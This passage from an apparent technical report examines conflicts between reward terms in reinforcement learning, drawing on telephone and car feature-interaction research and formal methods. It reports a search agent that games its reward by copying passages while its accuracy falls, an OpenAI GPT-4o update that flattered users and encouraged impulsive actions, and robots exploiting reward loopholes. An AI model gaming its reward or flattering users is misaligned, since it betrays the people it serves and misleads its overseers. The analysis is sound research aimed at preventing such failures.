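Correcting the check is a more direct repair. Klissarov and colleagues also tried a version of the task that counts a success only if the agent isn't hallucinating. Their method still performed well, though with a lower success rate, so the two rewards can work together once the check is corrected.

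### Five terms for a search agent

Verma's search agent is a small language model that answers questions by looking things up in Wikipedia. With a reward only for correct answers, it levelled off below the score of a smaller published agent. Verma concluded that the reward also had to teach the model how to search, and settled on a weighted sum of five terms:

| Term | Sign | What it measures | What it should prevent |
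|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | + | overlap between the answer and the reference answer, from 0 to 1 | wrong answers |
| Grounding | + | overlap between the answer and the retrieved passages | answering from memory |
| Cost | − | number of searches or turns | needless searching |
| Redundancy | − | similarity between queries | repeating a search |
| Action validity | − | malformed requests to the search tool | errors of format |

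The share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9% between steps 500 and 1,000 of training. At step 500, the agent's grounding was improving and it kept its searches under control. By step 1,000, its grounding score had reached about 88% and its training reward had also risen. Training collapsed at step 1,302, with responses growing until they hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

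Verma dates the split between reward and accuracy to step 1,302, but in these figures accuracy falls before step 1,000. A designer who watched only the reward would have had no reason to stop the run for at least 300 steps after accuracy fell. The problem showed up in a separate accuracy test on questions outside the training set.

Verma also says the agent searched a lot to look diligent, but at step 1,000 it made only about one query per question, which the cost and redundancy penalties encourage. An agent that searches once and copies its answer from the passage scores well on grounding and avoids both penalties, even if the answer is wrong.

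The training method may have strengthened this tendency. GRPO has the model make several attempts at each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose four attempts use one, two, three and four searches, with a penalty of 0.1 per search:

| Searches | Reward if all four are right | Reward if all four are wrong | Difference from the average, in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
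| 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.15 |
| 2 | 0.8 | −0.2 | +0.05 |
| 3 | 0.7 | −0.3 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.15 |

The model learns to search less just as strongly on questions it gets wrong as on questions it can already answer. The designer wants this on the ones it can answer, but the model may need to search more on the ones it gets wrong.

The five terms were compatible, since the agent at step 500 was more accurate and also behaved reasonably well. So it seems that one policy could satisfy every property but a different policy earned a higher total. Verma fixed this with a gate that makes the other four terms count only to the extent that the answer is correct.

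The evidence that the terms interacted is only moderate. F1 alone might account for some of the fall in accuracy. In an example log entry in Verma's book, an answer that begins "Ouagadougou is the capital" names the right city but scores 0.31 on F1 and 0 on exact match, because it is a sentence and not just a name. If the agent began to give longer answers, its exact-match accuracy would fall even if it still named the right answer as often as before. Verma's timeline gives no held-out F1 scores that could rule this out.

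Measurement is another problem. Verma tested one later checkpoint twice, on 500 questions per dataset each time, and got averages of 30.8% and 23.1%. The book does not resolve this 7.7-point discrepancy, which is larger than the 6.9-point fall in accuracy between steps 500 and 1,000. That fall is therefore convincing only if the accuracy figures for both steps come from exactly the same test.

The cause of the final collapse is less certain than the cause of the decline. Verma blames the reward's structure because a longer limit didn't help, but that experiment rules out only one alternative. In a later comparison, an agent trained on the ungated sum got worse without collapsing. Verma concludes that the gate improves the quality of learning but isn't needed for survival, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim that the ungated sum caused the collapse.

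Nobody knows which of the five terms were responsible, either. Verma planned to remove them one at a time, but the run without grounding ran out of memory at about step 618. Verma paused the run without the cost penalty at about step 250, and the run without the redundancy penalty had no result when the book was published.

### When one term did worse than several

The same project also produced evidence for combining terms. Verma trained an agent on F1 alone and stopped the run at about step 600 because it had collapsed. The agent kept searching without finding better answers, its attempts became more alike, and learning stalled. An agent trained on all five terms, with the gate, did not collapse under the same conditions.

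Verma's explanation is that several terms give the training algorithm several directions in which to improve, so the agent may still learn from one term after it has learned what it can from another. The example with four searches shows how this could work. Without the cost penalty, four right answers would all earn a reward of 1, and the model would learn nothing from that question because none would be above average. With the penalty, right answers that took fewer searches earn more, so the model learns to search less. The penalty is therefore useful when all the answers are right, even though it misleads the agent when they are all wrong.

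In Zave's terms, this is a good interaction, and a designer who responded to the five-term failure by deleting every term except F1 would have lost it. Verma adds that the protection depends on the terms measuring different things. If all five rose and fell with correctness, the agent would stop learning from all of them at about the same time.

However, this experiment compares F1 with the gated reward, not with the plain sum, so it doesn't separate the benefit of more terms from the benefit of the gate. Verma's experiment, described in an earlier chapter, also weakens the conclusion that a single term is bound to collapse. Verma replaced exact match with F1 and made two adjustments to the training algorithm, and the agent stopped collapsing, but it still had bad habits, such as answering from memory when it should have searched. The safer conclusion is that F1 alone failed to teach good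 searching in both experiments and caused a collapse in one.

### A bonus for staying uncertain

One badly chosen term explains most of what looks like another interaction in a third experiment with the search agent. The experiment concerns entropy, which measures how evenly a language model spreads probability over the possible next tokens. A model with very low entropy gives nearly the same response every time, so it stops discovering better ones. In the first version of the agent, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, and learning stalled.

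Verma responded by adding a reward for high entropy. With a large bonus, the agent's output became incoherent. A smaller bonus didn't keep entropy stable either. Verma concludes that no fixed weight can work, because the pressure towards low entropy changes during training while the bonus stays the same. A weight that is right at step 50 may be too weak at step 200 and too strong at step 400.

If that is correct, no constant weight can fix the interaction between the bonus and the rest of the reward. But results from two weights are weak evidence for a claim about all weights. The book also gives two conflicting summaries of what happened with the smaller bonus. In one, the collapse returned, and in the other, entropy grew out of control more slowly.

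The entropy bonus is enough to explain the incoherent text, without any interaction between reward terms. Entropy is highest when every possible next token is equally likely, so an agent trained only on the bonus would produce gibberish. A designer could have predicted this by asking what text would maximize the bonus.

Verma eventually solved the problem by removing the bonus and changing the training algorithm to limit updates on the few tokens that were driving entropy down. Entropy then declined slowly, from about 0.73 to about 0.64, without collapsing. Some conflicts that appear to be between reward terms may therefore be easier to fix in the training algorithm than in the reward.

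### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a process similar to telephone feature development. Staff test many small changes to training independently, combine them into one model and evaluate that model before release. The update discussed in the paper combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. According to the company's early assessment, each change "had looked beneficial individually", but together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy.

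One of the changes was a new reward term based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that it can favour agreeable answers. The company believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

To see how this could happen with invented numbers, suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer totals 0.74 and the flattering one 0.58. If the signals have equal weight, the honest answer totals 0.65 and the flattering one 0.70. Only the weights have changed, and the honest answer is still available, so this would be another case in which a different policy earns a higher total. OpenAI hasn't published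 the real weights or scores.

The combined model did go through testing, and most of the tests looked good:

- Evaluations on fixed sets of questions, including tests of behaviour, generally gave good results.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model.
- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy.
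- No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

OpenAI released the model because users responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was poorly suited to catching the problem. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, preferences between answers and patterns of use, so part of the test used the same kind of information as the new reward term. The NetHack success rate had a similar weakness because it relied on the same check as the reward.

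Of these cases, this one is the weakest evidence of an interaction. OpenAI says only that the changes "may have played a part", and it has published no results for models trained with one change at a time. Memory and fresher data also aren't reward terms, so if the changes interacted, the interaction may not have been between rewards.

The thumbs signal alone could also explain much of the failure. OpenAI suggested this in its first statement on the problem, which said that the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025, a post on the company's user forum). Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee whose comments appear in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. Training a model with the thumbs signal but without the other changes would help settle the question. If that model were just as sycophantic,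 the memory and data changes would matter much less.

On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

The longer-term changes mostly concern testing. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence is a tester's judgement and user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before launch. OpenAI didn't say in the post-mortem whether it kept the thumbs signal in the reward or what weight the signal would have.

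## Writing down what each term is for and checking for conflict

Software engineers try to avoid gaps like OpenAI's missing sycophancy test by writing down each feature's properties before building the feature. If the properties are precise enough, a computer can search them for conflicts. A reward designer might do the same for each reward term before paying for a training run.

### Three formal approaches

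Calder and colleagues sorted the formal work on telephone features into three approaches:

| Approach | What the engineer writes | What counts as an interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Properties only | logical statements of what each feature should do | the statements cannot all be true together |
| Behaviour only | a machine with states and transitions for each feature | a deadlock, an endless loop, or nondeterminism, meaning a state with more than one possible next move |
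| Properties and behaviour | both | the combined machine violates a property that held for one feature alone |

The case of Ann, Ben and Carl shows how the approaches differ. An engineer who describes only properties can check whether "no call from Ann's line reaches Carl" and "a call to Ben's busy line reaches Carl" can both be true. They can, as long as Ann never calls Ben while he is on the phone, so the consistency check passes. An engineer who describes only behaviour can find a state in which the network could either forward Ann's call or block it, but can't tell whether anybody would object to the outcome. With both descriptions, a computer can trace Ann's call through the network's behaviour and report which property fails.

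Calder and colleagues thought that writing a formal description was useful in itself, because it forced engineers to state their assumptions. They cite Hoover and Rochefort, who considered initial "accidental" correctness a major cause of interactions. A feature is accidentally correct if it works only because some unstated assumption happens to hold. The courier robot's reward is accidentally correct in the training building, where the detour takes less than 10 minutes.

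The right level of detail is hard to find. If a description is too sparse, it may not state what a feature leaves unchanged, a difficulty logicians call the frame problem. If the description includes too much of the implementation, the analysis may report interactions that aren't real.

In most logics, it is also true that a new statement never makes an old conclusion false, but a new feature can. One researcher, Hall, dealt with this by separating each feature's "foreground" behaviour from its "background" behaviour, which eliminated many false alarms. This separation is harder to make in a reward, because a new term changes the total wherever the term isn't zero.

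When the review appeared, researchers had used these methods in telephony both to confirm interactions they expected and to find new ones, but the reviewers judged that most published results were still at the proof-of-concept stage.

### A pump that should be both on and off

Ann's and Ben's properties are consistent except in one circumstance. Requirements engineers, who work out what a system should do, call such a circumstance a boundary condition. *Managing conflicts in goal-driven requirements engineering* (van Lamsweerde, Darimont and Letier, 1998) studies the inconsistencies that arise when engineers collect goals from many people, where "goals" are what this report calls properties. In its analysis, engineers identify the boundary conditions, assess how likely and how severe each one is, and then change the goals to resolve the conflicts.

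Carvalho, Degiovanni and colleagues (2023), in *ACoRe*, use the standard example of a pump that removes water from a mine. High water may flood the mine, but running the pump when methane is present may cause an explosion. They write the goals in linear temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic:

- □ means "at every step".
- ◇ means "at this step or some later one".
- ○ means "at the next step".
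- ¬ means "not", and → means "if … then".

Let h mean that the water is high, m that methane is present, and p that the pump is on.

| | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | □(m → ○¬p) | Whenever there is methane, the pump is off at the next step. |
| Goal 2 | □(h → ○p) | Whenever the water is high, the pump is on at the next step. |
| Fact about the mine | □((p ∧ ○p) → ○○¬h) | If the pump runs for two steps in a row, the water is not high at the step after that. |
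| Boundary condition | ◇(h ∧ m) | At some step the water is high and there is methane. |

The goals are consistent, since the water might never rise. But if the water is high and there is methane at step 5, Goal 1 requires the pump to be off at step 6 and Goal 2 requires it to be on, so no controller can satisfy both.

A formal boundary condition has to pass three tests. It must make the goals inconsistent, given the facts about the mine. Dropping any one goal must remove the inconsistency, which shows that every goal contributes to it. And the condition can't simply state that some goal fails, ¬(Goal 1 ∧ Goal 2), because such a statement contradicts any set of goals and so gives the engineer no useful information.

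Formulas that pass these tests can still be unhelpful. *Identifying Boundary Conditions with the Syntax and Semantic Information of Goals* (2022) gives another boundary condition for the same pump:

(h ∧ ○¬p) ∨ ◇(m ∧ ○p)

In words, either the water is high now and the pump is off at the next step, or at some point there is methane and the pump is on at the next step. This describes a pump that is already violating a goal, whereas "high water and methane" describes a situation an engineer can look out for.

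Degiovanni, Molina and colleagues (2018) searched for boundary conditions with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters candidate formulas and keeps the best ones. It found conditions that related methods could not generate and handled specifications too large for those methods.

The two obvious repairs for the pump are to weaken Goal 2 to □((h ∧ ¬m) → ○p), so that the pump stays off when there is methane, and to weaken Goal 1 to □((m ∧ ¬h) → ○¬p), so that it runs when the water is high. Carvalho and colleagues wrote a program that searches for such repairs and favors small changes, on the assumption that the engineer's goals are nearly right. It found both pump repairs and produced repairs for all 25 specifications they took from the literature. It produced something similar to the handwritten repair in 3 of the 8 cases that had one. The program can't determine which pump repair is better,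 because that depends on whether a flood would be worse than an explosion.

### Model checking seven car safety features

*Detection of Feature Interactions in Automotive Active Safety Features* (Juarez Dominguez, 2012) is a more realistic test of formal methods. It looks for conflicts between seven features that can control a car without the driver's input. Juarez Dominguez had seen experts at General Motors meet and list the scenarios in which they thought features might interact. Such a list may be incomplete, and the experts have to revise it whenever a feature changes.

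Juarez Dominguez instead defined interactions by the actuators that the features control. A car has few of these, 10 to 20 by the estimate of Juarez-Dominguez and colleagues, so an expert can name them all and decide when two requests conflict. In this study, brake and throttle requests ranged from 0 to 100, and steering was −1 for right, 0 for centred and 1 for left. There were two kinds of conflict:

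- **Same actuator:** two features send sufficiently different requests to one actuator. For the brake, the difference had to exceed 30.
- **Conflicting actuators:** two features send requests to different actuators that work against each other, such as a brake request above 40 and a throttle request above 30.

The property to check is that two features never conflict. For the brake, this means the two features' brake values never differ by more than 30, written □¬(|brake₁ − brake₂| > 30). This definition of conflict doesn't mention what any feature is for, so it still applies when engineers add or change one.

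The features were written in Stateflow, a graphical language for state machines widely used by car and aircraft makers. Juarez Dominguez wrote a program to translate them for SMV, a model checker, which searches all the reachable states of a system. If SMV finds a violation, it reports a counterexample, a sequence of steps that leads to the violation. The translation kept the names of states and transitions so engineers could trace a counterexample in their own diagrams.

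A model checker normally stops at the first counterexample, and engineers fix that fault and run the checker again. Juarez Dominguez argued that this is risky for feature interactions. Suppose the first counterexample shows collision avoidance requesting hard braking while emergency vehicle avoidance, which pulls the car over to let an ambulance pass, requests soft braking. The engineers might decide that collision avoidance always takes priority. But in another situation collision avoidance may request soft braking while the other feature requests harder braking, and the new rule would make the car brake too gently. A reward designer who changes a weight after seeing one failure runs a similar risk.

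Listing every counterexample isn't practical either, because many differ only in details. In a small model of an air conditioner, three counterexamples had different temperature readings but followed the same path through the state machine, and correcting one condition fixed them all. Juarez Dominguez therefore wrote a second program, Alfie, that groups counterexamples into classes. After each counterexample, Alfie adds an exception to the property that covers the whole class, then reruns the model checker, until it finds no more counterexamples. The engineer can choose how finely to divide the classes, for example by the states in which the conflict occurs, by the last transitions before it, or by the whole path.

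Seven features make 21 pairs, and some pairs share several actuators. Juarez Dominguez ran 22 checks for conflicts over the same actuator and 27 for conflicts between different actuators, and found interactions in four of each:

| Features | Actuators | Classes by final states | Classes by last transitions | Classes by path | Time for paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane guide, emergency vehicle avoidance | steering | 1 | 4 | 9 | 5 minutes |
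| Parking space centring, emergency vehicle avoidance | steering | 1 | 2 | 3 | 22 seconds |
| Cruise control, emergency vehicle avoidance | throttle | 3 | 2 | 3 | about 80 minutes |
| Collision avoidance, emergency vehicle avoidance | brake | 1 | 6 | at least 44 | 158 hours, incomplete |
| Cruise control, emergency vehicle avoidance | throttle and brake | 3 | 3 | 4 | 34 minutes |
| Cruise control, lane guide | throttle and steering | 3 | 2 | 3 | 11 minutes |
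| Cruise control, collision avoidance | throttle and brake | 3 | 4 | at least 15 | 231 hours, incomplete |
| Collision avoidance, emergency vehicle avoidance | throttle and brake | 1 | 6 | at least 33 | 281 hours, incomplete |

The coarser groupings took at most about nine minutes. The searches by path were much slower, and three of them ran out of memory in places on a machine with 32 gigabytes. The number of states wasn't decisive here, although engineers usually blame such failures on state explosion, the rapid growth in the number of states as a system gets larger. Lane guide and emergency vehicle avoidance together have about 4.4 trillion reachable states, and that search finished in five minutes. Collision avoidance and emergency vehicle avoidance have only 2.6 billion, but so many different paths lead to a conflict that the list of exceptions became too long for the model checker.

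These results hold only for the model. No public set of such features existed, so Juarez Dominguez designed all seven with help from an engineer. The features don't cover what happens when a component fails. The model also leaves out the car's physics and lets sensor readings change freely, so a warning of an imminent collision can turn into a mild warning one step later. Some of the conflicts may therefore be impossible on a real road. The study covers only requests made at the same moment, so it misses conflicts in which a brake request arrives while an earlier throttle request is still taking effect.

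The results also depend on the thresholds, and one seems to have hidden a conflict. The property for throttle and steering covers only a throttle request above 40 combined with a steering request above 0. A right turn is −1, so the property misses right turns. The counterexamples imply that emergency vehicle avoidance steers right when it pulls over, and that cruise control can request acceleration at the same time. The study reports a conflict between these two features over throttle and brake, but not over throttle and steering. Juarez Dominguez says that choosing thresholds that don't miss dangerous interactions is an outstanding problem.

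### A boundary condition for the courier robot

The courier robot has two properties for each trip. Let d mean that the parcel is delivered, c that the robot is passing close to somebody, and b that every route to the destination passes somebody.

| | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Property of T | ◇d | The robot delivers the parcel. |
| Property of P | □¬c | The robot never passes anybody closely. |
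| Fact about the building | (b ∧ ◇d) → ◇c | If every route passes somebody and the robot delivers, it passes somebody closely. |

The boundary condition b is that every route passes somebody. When b holds, a robot that delivers must violate P's property. Both properties are needed for the conflict, because the robot could deliver if P's were dropped and stay put if T's were dropped.

But b is false in all three of the robot's buildings, because each has a detour that passes nobody. The check would find no problem, yet the robot fails in two of them. The check tests whether the robot could satisfy both properties, but the robot does whatever scores highest.

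The designer can get a better boundary condition by adding an assumption about the robot, namely that it always picks the option with the highest T + P. Suppose that the clear route takes D minutes, and that the direct route takes m minutes and passes k people. The scores are:

- clear route: 10 − D
- direct route: 10 − m − 3k
- staying put: 0

If k is at least 1, only the clear route satisfies both properties. The robot won't choose it if either of the other options scores higher, so the boundary condition is

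D > 10 or D > m + 3k

In the training building, D is 8, which is less than both 10 and 5 + 6 = 11, so there is no conflict. In the other two, D is 12, which is too long. The formula also predicts a failure that doesn't occur in any of the three buildings. If the clear route takes nine minutes and the direct route takes five and passes one person, the direct route scores higher, 2 to 1. A designer who checked only that the detour took less than 10 minutes would miss this failure.

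The designer could estimate D, m and k from a floor plan and knowing roughly where people stand, without training anything. However, the prediction holds only for a robot that picks the highest score, not for one that has memorised the detour.

### What carries over to reward terms

Some terms already have a natural property. *CARO*'s joint position limit penalises a four-legged robot for moving its joints too far, so its property is □(every joint is within its limits). The collision term's property is just as easy to write. The torque penalty has no natural property. The designer could write "torque never exceeds 30 newton-metres", but would have to choose that number just for the check, because it isn't in the reward. As in the car study, a badly chosen threshold can hide a conflict.

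Looking for shared actuators is less useful for rewards. If a designer listed what each of *CARO*'s terms affects, the velocity term would conflict with most of the others, because almost any movement of the legs incurs some penalty for torque, acceleration or changes of action. The designer intended those conflicts. In the car study, by contrast, only 8 of 49 checks found an interaction, which is few enough for engineers to examine each one.

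Checking pairs of terms isn't enough either. Juarez Dominguez could check car features in pairs because no feature's output directly triggers another feature, but reward terms are added together. Suppose a delivery is worth 5 and the only route incurs two different penalties of 3 each. The robot will deliver if the reward includes only one of the penalties, since the total is 2, but it will stay put if the reward includes both, since the total is then −1.

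The hardest requirement to meet is a model of behaviour, because there is no policy to check until training ends. The designer can assume that training finds the best policy, as in the courier example, and in a small enough environment a computer can work out what that policy would do. This soon becomes impractical for a walking robot. Twelve joints with ten possible positions each have 10¹² combinations, before counting speeds or the shape of the ground.

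A model also has to include whatever the agent might exploit. The three options for the courier robot don't include tipping the parcel off the tray, so checking them can't reveal that trick. A model of the NetHack task would have to include how hallucination changes the way the game draws monsters, and an engineer who knew to include that would probably have corrected the faulty check directly.

Some designers avoid part of this difficulty by writing the reward itself in a formal language. A reward machine is a state machine whose state changes when certain events occur, and the reward for an event depends on the current state. For the courier robot, the machine could start in the state "carrying" and move to "arrived" when the robot reaches the right desk. An empty tray would earn the reward only in the state "arrived", so tipping the parcel off at the start would earn nothing. Because the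 machine is small, a model checker can confirm that no sequence of events leads to the reward without an arrival, but it can't confirm that the sensor detects arrivals correctly. The machine also doesn't change the exchange rate between minutes and people, so a robot earning T + P would still stay put in the second building.

A designer can also reward the robot for satisfying a temporal-logic formula, such as ◇d ∧ □¬c, which means "deliver the parcel and never pass anybody closely". Only the detour satisfies this formula in the three buildings, so a robot that maximised this reward would always take the detour. A program can also check in advance whether the formula is satisfiable in a given model, which would reveal a building where every route is blocked. However, the formula is either true or false for a whole trip. A robot that nearly succeeds gets no more reward than one that never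 moves, so it may have as little to learn from as the NetHack agent trained only on the reward for finding the oracle. The designer also can't trade one requirement against the other. If every route passes somebody closely, the robot gets no reward whatever it does, even if a single close pass would have been acceptable.

### Rules in plain language

Developers of language models often write down what they want in ordinary sentences. Some companies publish these rules as a "constitution" or "model specification", and other language models may use them to judge answers during training. The rules then serve as properties and also help determine the reward. A language model can read them, but a logic program cannot check them directly.

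He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models notice contradictions in instructions in *ConInstruct*. They wrote 100 basic requests, such as one for an email, and used GPT-4o to add detailed constraints and then further constraints that contradicted them. One email had to contain exactly five sentences and also at least ten. People checked and corrected the results. This gave 864 instructions with one conflict each, and the models had to answer whether each instruction contained a conflict.

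The scores are F1 scores, which here combine the share of conflicts a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct:

| Model | Same type of constraint | Different types | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.7 | 89.2 | 91.5 |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 87.7 | 86.3 | 87.3 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 92.7 | 74.6 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4o | 88.3 | 78.3 | 84.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.2 | 57.7 | 74.1 |
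| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 68.3 | 64.8 | 67.1 |

About half of the instructions in each test had no conflict, so a program that always answered "yes" would score about 67. Gemini-1.5-Flash did no better. Most models were worse at spotting conflicts between different types of constraint, such as a required keyword and a required phrase. This matters for rewards because their terms usually measure different things. The newest model tested dates from September 2025, so today's best models would probably score higher.

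The test is also easier than the designer's task. The annotators rewrote ambiguous conflicts, such as "150 to 200 words" alongside "the email must be brief", so the remaining contradictions held in every circumstance. A boundary condition is harder to find because the rules look compatible until somebody thinks of a situation in which they conflict.

Even models that can detect a conflict often don't mention it. When He and colleagues gave models instructions with one or two conflicts, without asking them to look for conflicts, GPT-4o answered without comment in 97.5% of cases. Claude-4.5-Sonnet pointed out the conflict in 45%. In three types of conflict that they examined more closely, models were more likely to follow whichever constraint came later, so the order of the sentences influenced the outcome without anyone intending it. Telling the models to look for conflicts helped but also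 caused false alarms. GPT-4o then asked for clarification on 96% of the instructions with a conflict and on 40% of those without one. A designer who uses a language model to check a list of rules should therefore ask about conflicts explicitly and expect to discard many of the warnings.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, came closer to searching for boundary conditions. They started from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations and drew 150,000 random pairs. Language models wrote requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one example, a user wants a paragraph for a board meeting that promises a 50% saving from moving to the cloud, with no caveats, so doing the task as asked conflicts with what is good for the business. After adding versions that leaned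 towards one value or the other, the researchers had more than 410,000 scenarios.

They gave the scenarios to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. For each of the two values, another model scored every answer from 0 (strongly against the value) to 6 (strongly for it). They measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores, using whichever value divided the models more. They counted a scenario as high in disagreement if the standard deviation was at least 1.5, the figure that results if half the models score 1 and half score 4. In a varied subset of about 300,000 scenarios, more than 70,000 showed substantial disagreement across most of the models.

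Disagreement between companies' models doesn't prove that a specification is faulty, since each company trains its models differently. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested five OpenAI models, all trained to follow the same published specification. Three language models judged by majority vote whether each answer complied. All five models failed to comply in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios and in 5.1% of those where the OpenAI models disagreed with each other. The rate was 0.7% in the range with the least disagreement and 9.7% in the range with the most.

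The researchers reason that if five very different answers all violate the specification, there may be no answer that satisfies it. When they read such cases, they found principles that contradicted each other and wording open to several interpretations. In other cases, very different answers all passed, so the specification gave no guidance on which was better. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that when principles conflict or leave gaps, annotators and training algorithms determine the outcome. The reward then depends on choices that the specification's writers never made.

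The method is better at finding suspicious cases than at proving contradictions. Five models can fail for the same reason even if a good answer exists, especially if one company trained them all in similar ways. The judges were also unreliable, and any two of them agreed only about 70% of the time. In the range with the most disagreement, all five models failed in 9.7% of scenarios by majority vote, but in 49.4% if a single judge's objection was enough to fail an answer. Much of the difference came from how the judges interpreted the specification, so a designer can use their disagreements to find rules that need clearer definitions or more examples.

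## Choosing weights, gates and priorities

A designer who finds that two properties conflict still has to decide how to resolve the conflict. Telephone and car engineers often choose one rule for a whole class of conflicts before they know which features will clash, so that they don't have to write a separate resolution for every pair. A reward designer has to choose a rule for combining reward terms before training anyway, and the weighted sum is only one option.

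### Priorities and chains on the telephone

Zave's busy treatments follow the simplest rule, under which only the highest-ranking treatment that applies takes effect. An engineer who adds a treatment only has to choose its rank.

This rule covers only features that respond to the same event. According to *Distributed Feature Composition*, a project web page, Zave and Michael Jackson devised a more general scheme in December 1996. In Distributed Feature Composition (DFC), every feature is a separate program called a box, and the boxes form a chain between the two phones. A router builds the chain as it sets up the call, choosing each box based on the two addresses, the customers' subscribed features, a list of which features come before which, and the history carried in the setup signal. A box with nothing to do is invisible to its neighbours, and no box needs information about what is at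 the other end of its connections. Engineers can therefore add or remove a box without changing the others.

The order of the boxes in the chain determines which feature takes precedence. Suppose Ben has both forwarding and voice mail, and his line is busy. The busy signal travels back from his phone along the chain. If the forwarding box is closer to the phone, it gets the signal first and redirects the call, so the signal never reaches the voice mail box. Swapping the two boxes gives the opposite result.

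A fixed priority order can still be wrong for some calls. In one of Zave's examples, Alice calls a sales group, and the group's feature forwards the call to Bob, whose mobile phone is off. Bob's voice mail answers. Giving it priority is right for his personal calls, but here it would be much better to try another salesperson.

DFC worked in commercial service. AT&T used it for the advanced features of CallVantage, its first public internet telephone service, which had 100,000 customers. Bond, Cheung and colleagues reported in a 2005 talk, *Experience with Component-Based Development of a Telecommunication Service*, that the team delivered eleven complex features in two months. A typical call between two subscribers passed through about 20 boxes. The team analysed feature interactions during design and found very few bugs in the features. Most maintenance problems came from connecting DFC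 to other, immature equipment. AT&T later used DFC for its internal teleconferencing, which carried millions of user minutes each working day.

All of this evidence comes from people who built DFC, and they had no similar project without it for comparison. They did acknowledge that the software was slow at first and that they struggled throughout the project to speed it up. They also called DFC "a radical and unpopular technology" in the industry, because it put modularity ahead of performance and existing standards.

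### One rule for each part of a car

A car's features run in parallel, so they have no natural chain. Bocovich and Atlee also object to ranking features in general. In a conflict, only the winning feature's request is carried out, and the engineer may have to consider up to n! orderings of n features, which is 120 for five features and about 3.6 million for ten.

They proposed one rule for each controlled variable, such as steering or brake pressure. At each step, every feature submits its requests without knowing about the other features. The software sorts the requests by variable and passes each group to a small program called a resolver, which computes a single result. The resolver looks at the requested values and at broad categories, such as "safety", but not at which feature sent them. They wrote six rules:

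| Variable | Which requests come first | How the resolver combines them |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | the driver's, then safety features', then others' | takes the lowest |
| Steering | the driver's, then all features' | takes the average |
| Brake pressure | safety features', then the driver's, then others' | takes the highest, or the average of the safety requests if the car is swaying |
| Warning light | no order | shows each in turn, strongest first |
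| Warning chime | no order | plays the most urgent |
| Air flow | air quality, then temperature | takes the highest |

Kästner and colleagues describe a similar rule for self-driving cars. If cruise control, emergency braking and the map give different speeds, the car uses the lowest, on the assumption that slower is safer.

Bocovich and Atlee applied their method to 24 car features based on an industrial partner's specifications. These features make 276 pairs but control only eight variables, and only six of those had more than one feature acting on them, so six rules were enough. A new feature needs a new rule only if it controls something new. They also proved that the resolvers never issue conflicting values for the same variable.

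The study tested whether engineers could express suitable rules, not whether the rules produce good driving. Bocovich and Atlee say that, for their purposes, it doesn't matter whether their rules are the right ones. They also leave out the effects of one variable on another, which matters because their table gives the driver priority for acceleration but safety features priority for braking. If a driver presses the accelerator while a safety feature brakes, one resolver may pass on the acceleration and the other the braking, so the results conflict even though each resolver worked as designed.

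Averaging can fail too. If one feature steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, averaging their commands steers straight into it. Kästner and colleagues argue more generally that such rules work well because they rely on knowledge of one domain, which also makes them hard to transfer to another.

Taking the lowest value works poorly for rewards. Speed requests all use the same unit, but reward terms usually don't. If the courier robot's reward were the lower of T and P, the detour in the training building would score 0, the lower of 2 and 0. Staying put would also score 0, so the robot would have no reason to deliver anything.

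### How GRPO turns a total into a training signal

Designers usually start with a weighted sum and adjust the weights, but a training algorithm may transform the total before it affects the policy. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, work from the chipmaker NVIDIA, examined this step in GRPO. GRPO adds up the reward terms for each of the G attempts at a question, then gives attempt j an advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages it:

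Aⱼ = (Rⱼ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G)

Here R is the total reward and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the totals are. Dividing by it puts all questions on the same scale, but also discards information. Suppose there are two terms, each worth 0 or 1, and two attempts. If the totals are 0 and 1, their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.7071, so the advantages are −0.7071 and 0.7071. If the totals are 0 and 2, the gap and the standard deviation both double, so the advantages stay the same, and the attempt that satisfies both terms gets no more credit than it would for satisfying one.

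GDPO, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, applies the formula to each term separately and then adds the results:

| Totals of the two attempts | GRPO | GRPO without dividing by std | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.7071, 0.7071 | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.7071, 0.7071 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.7071, 0.7071 | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.7071, 0.7071 |
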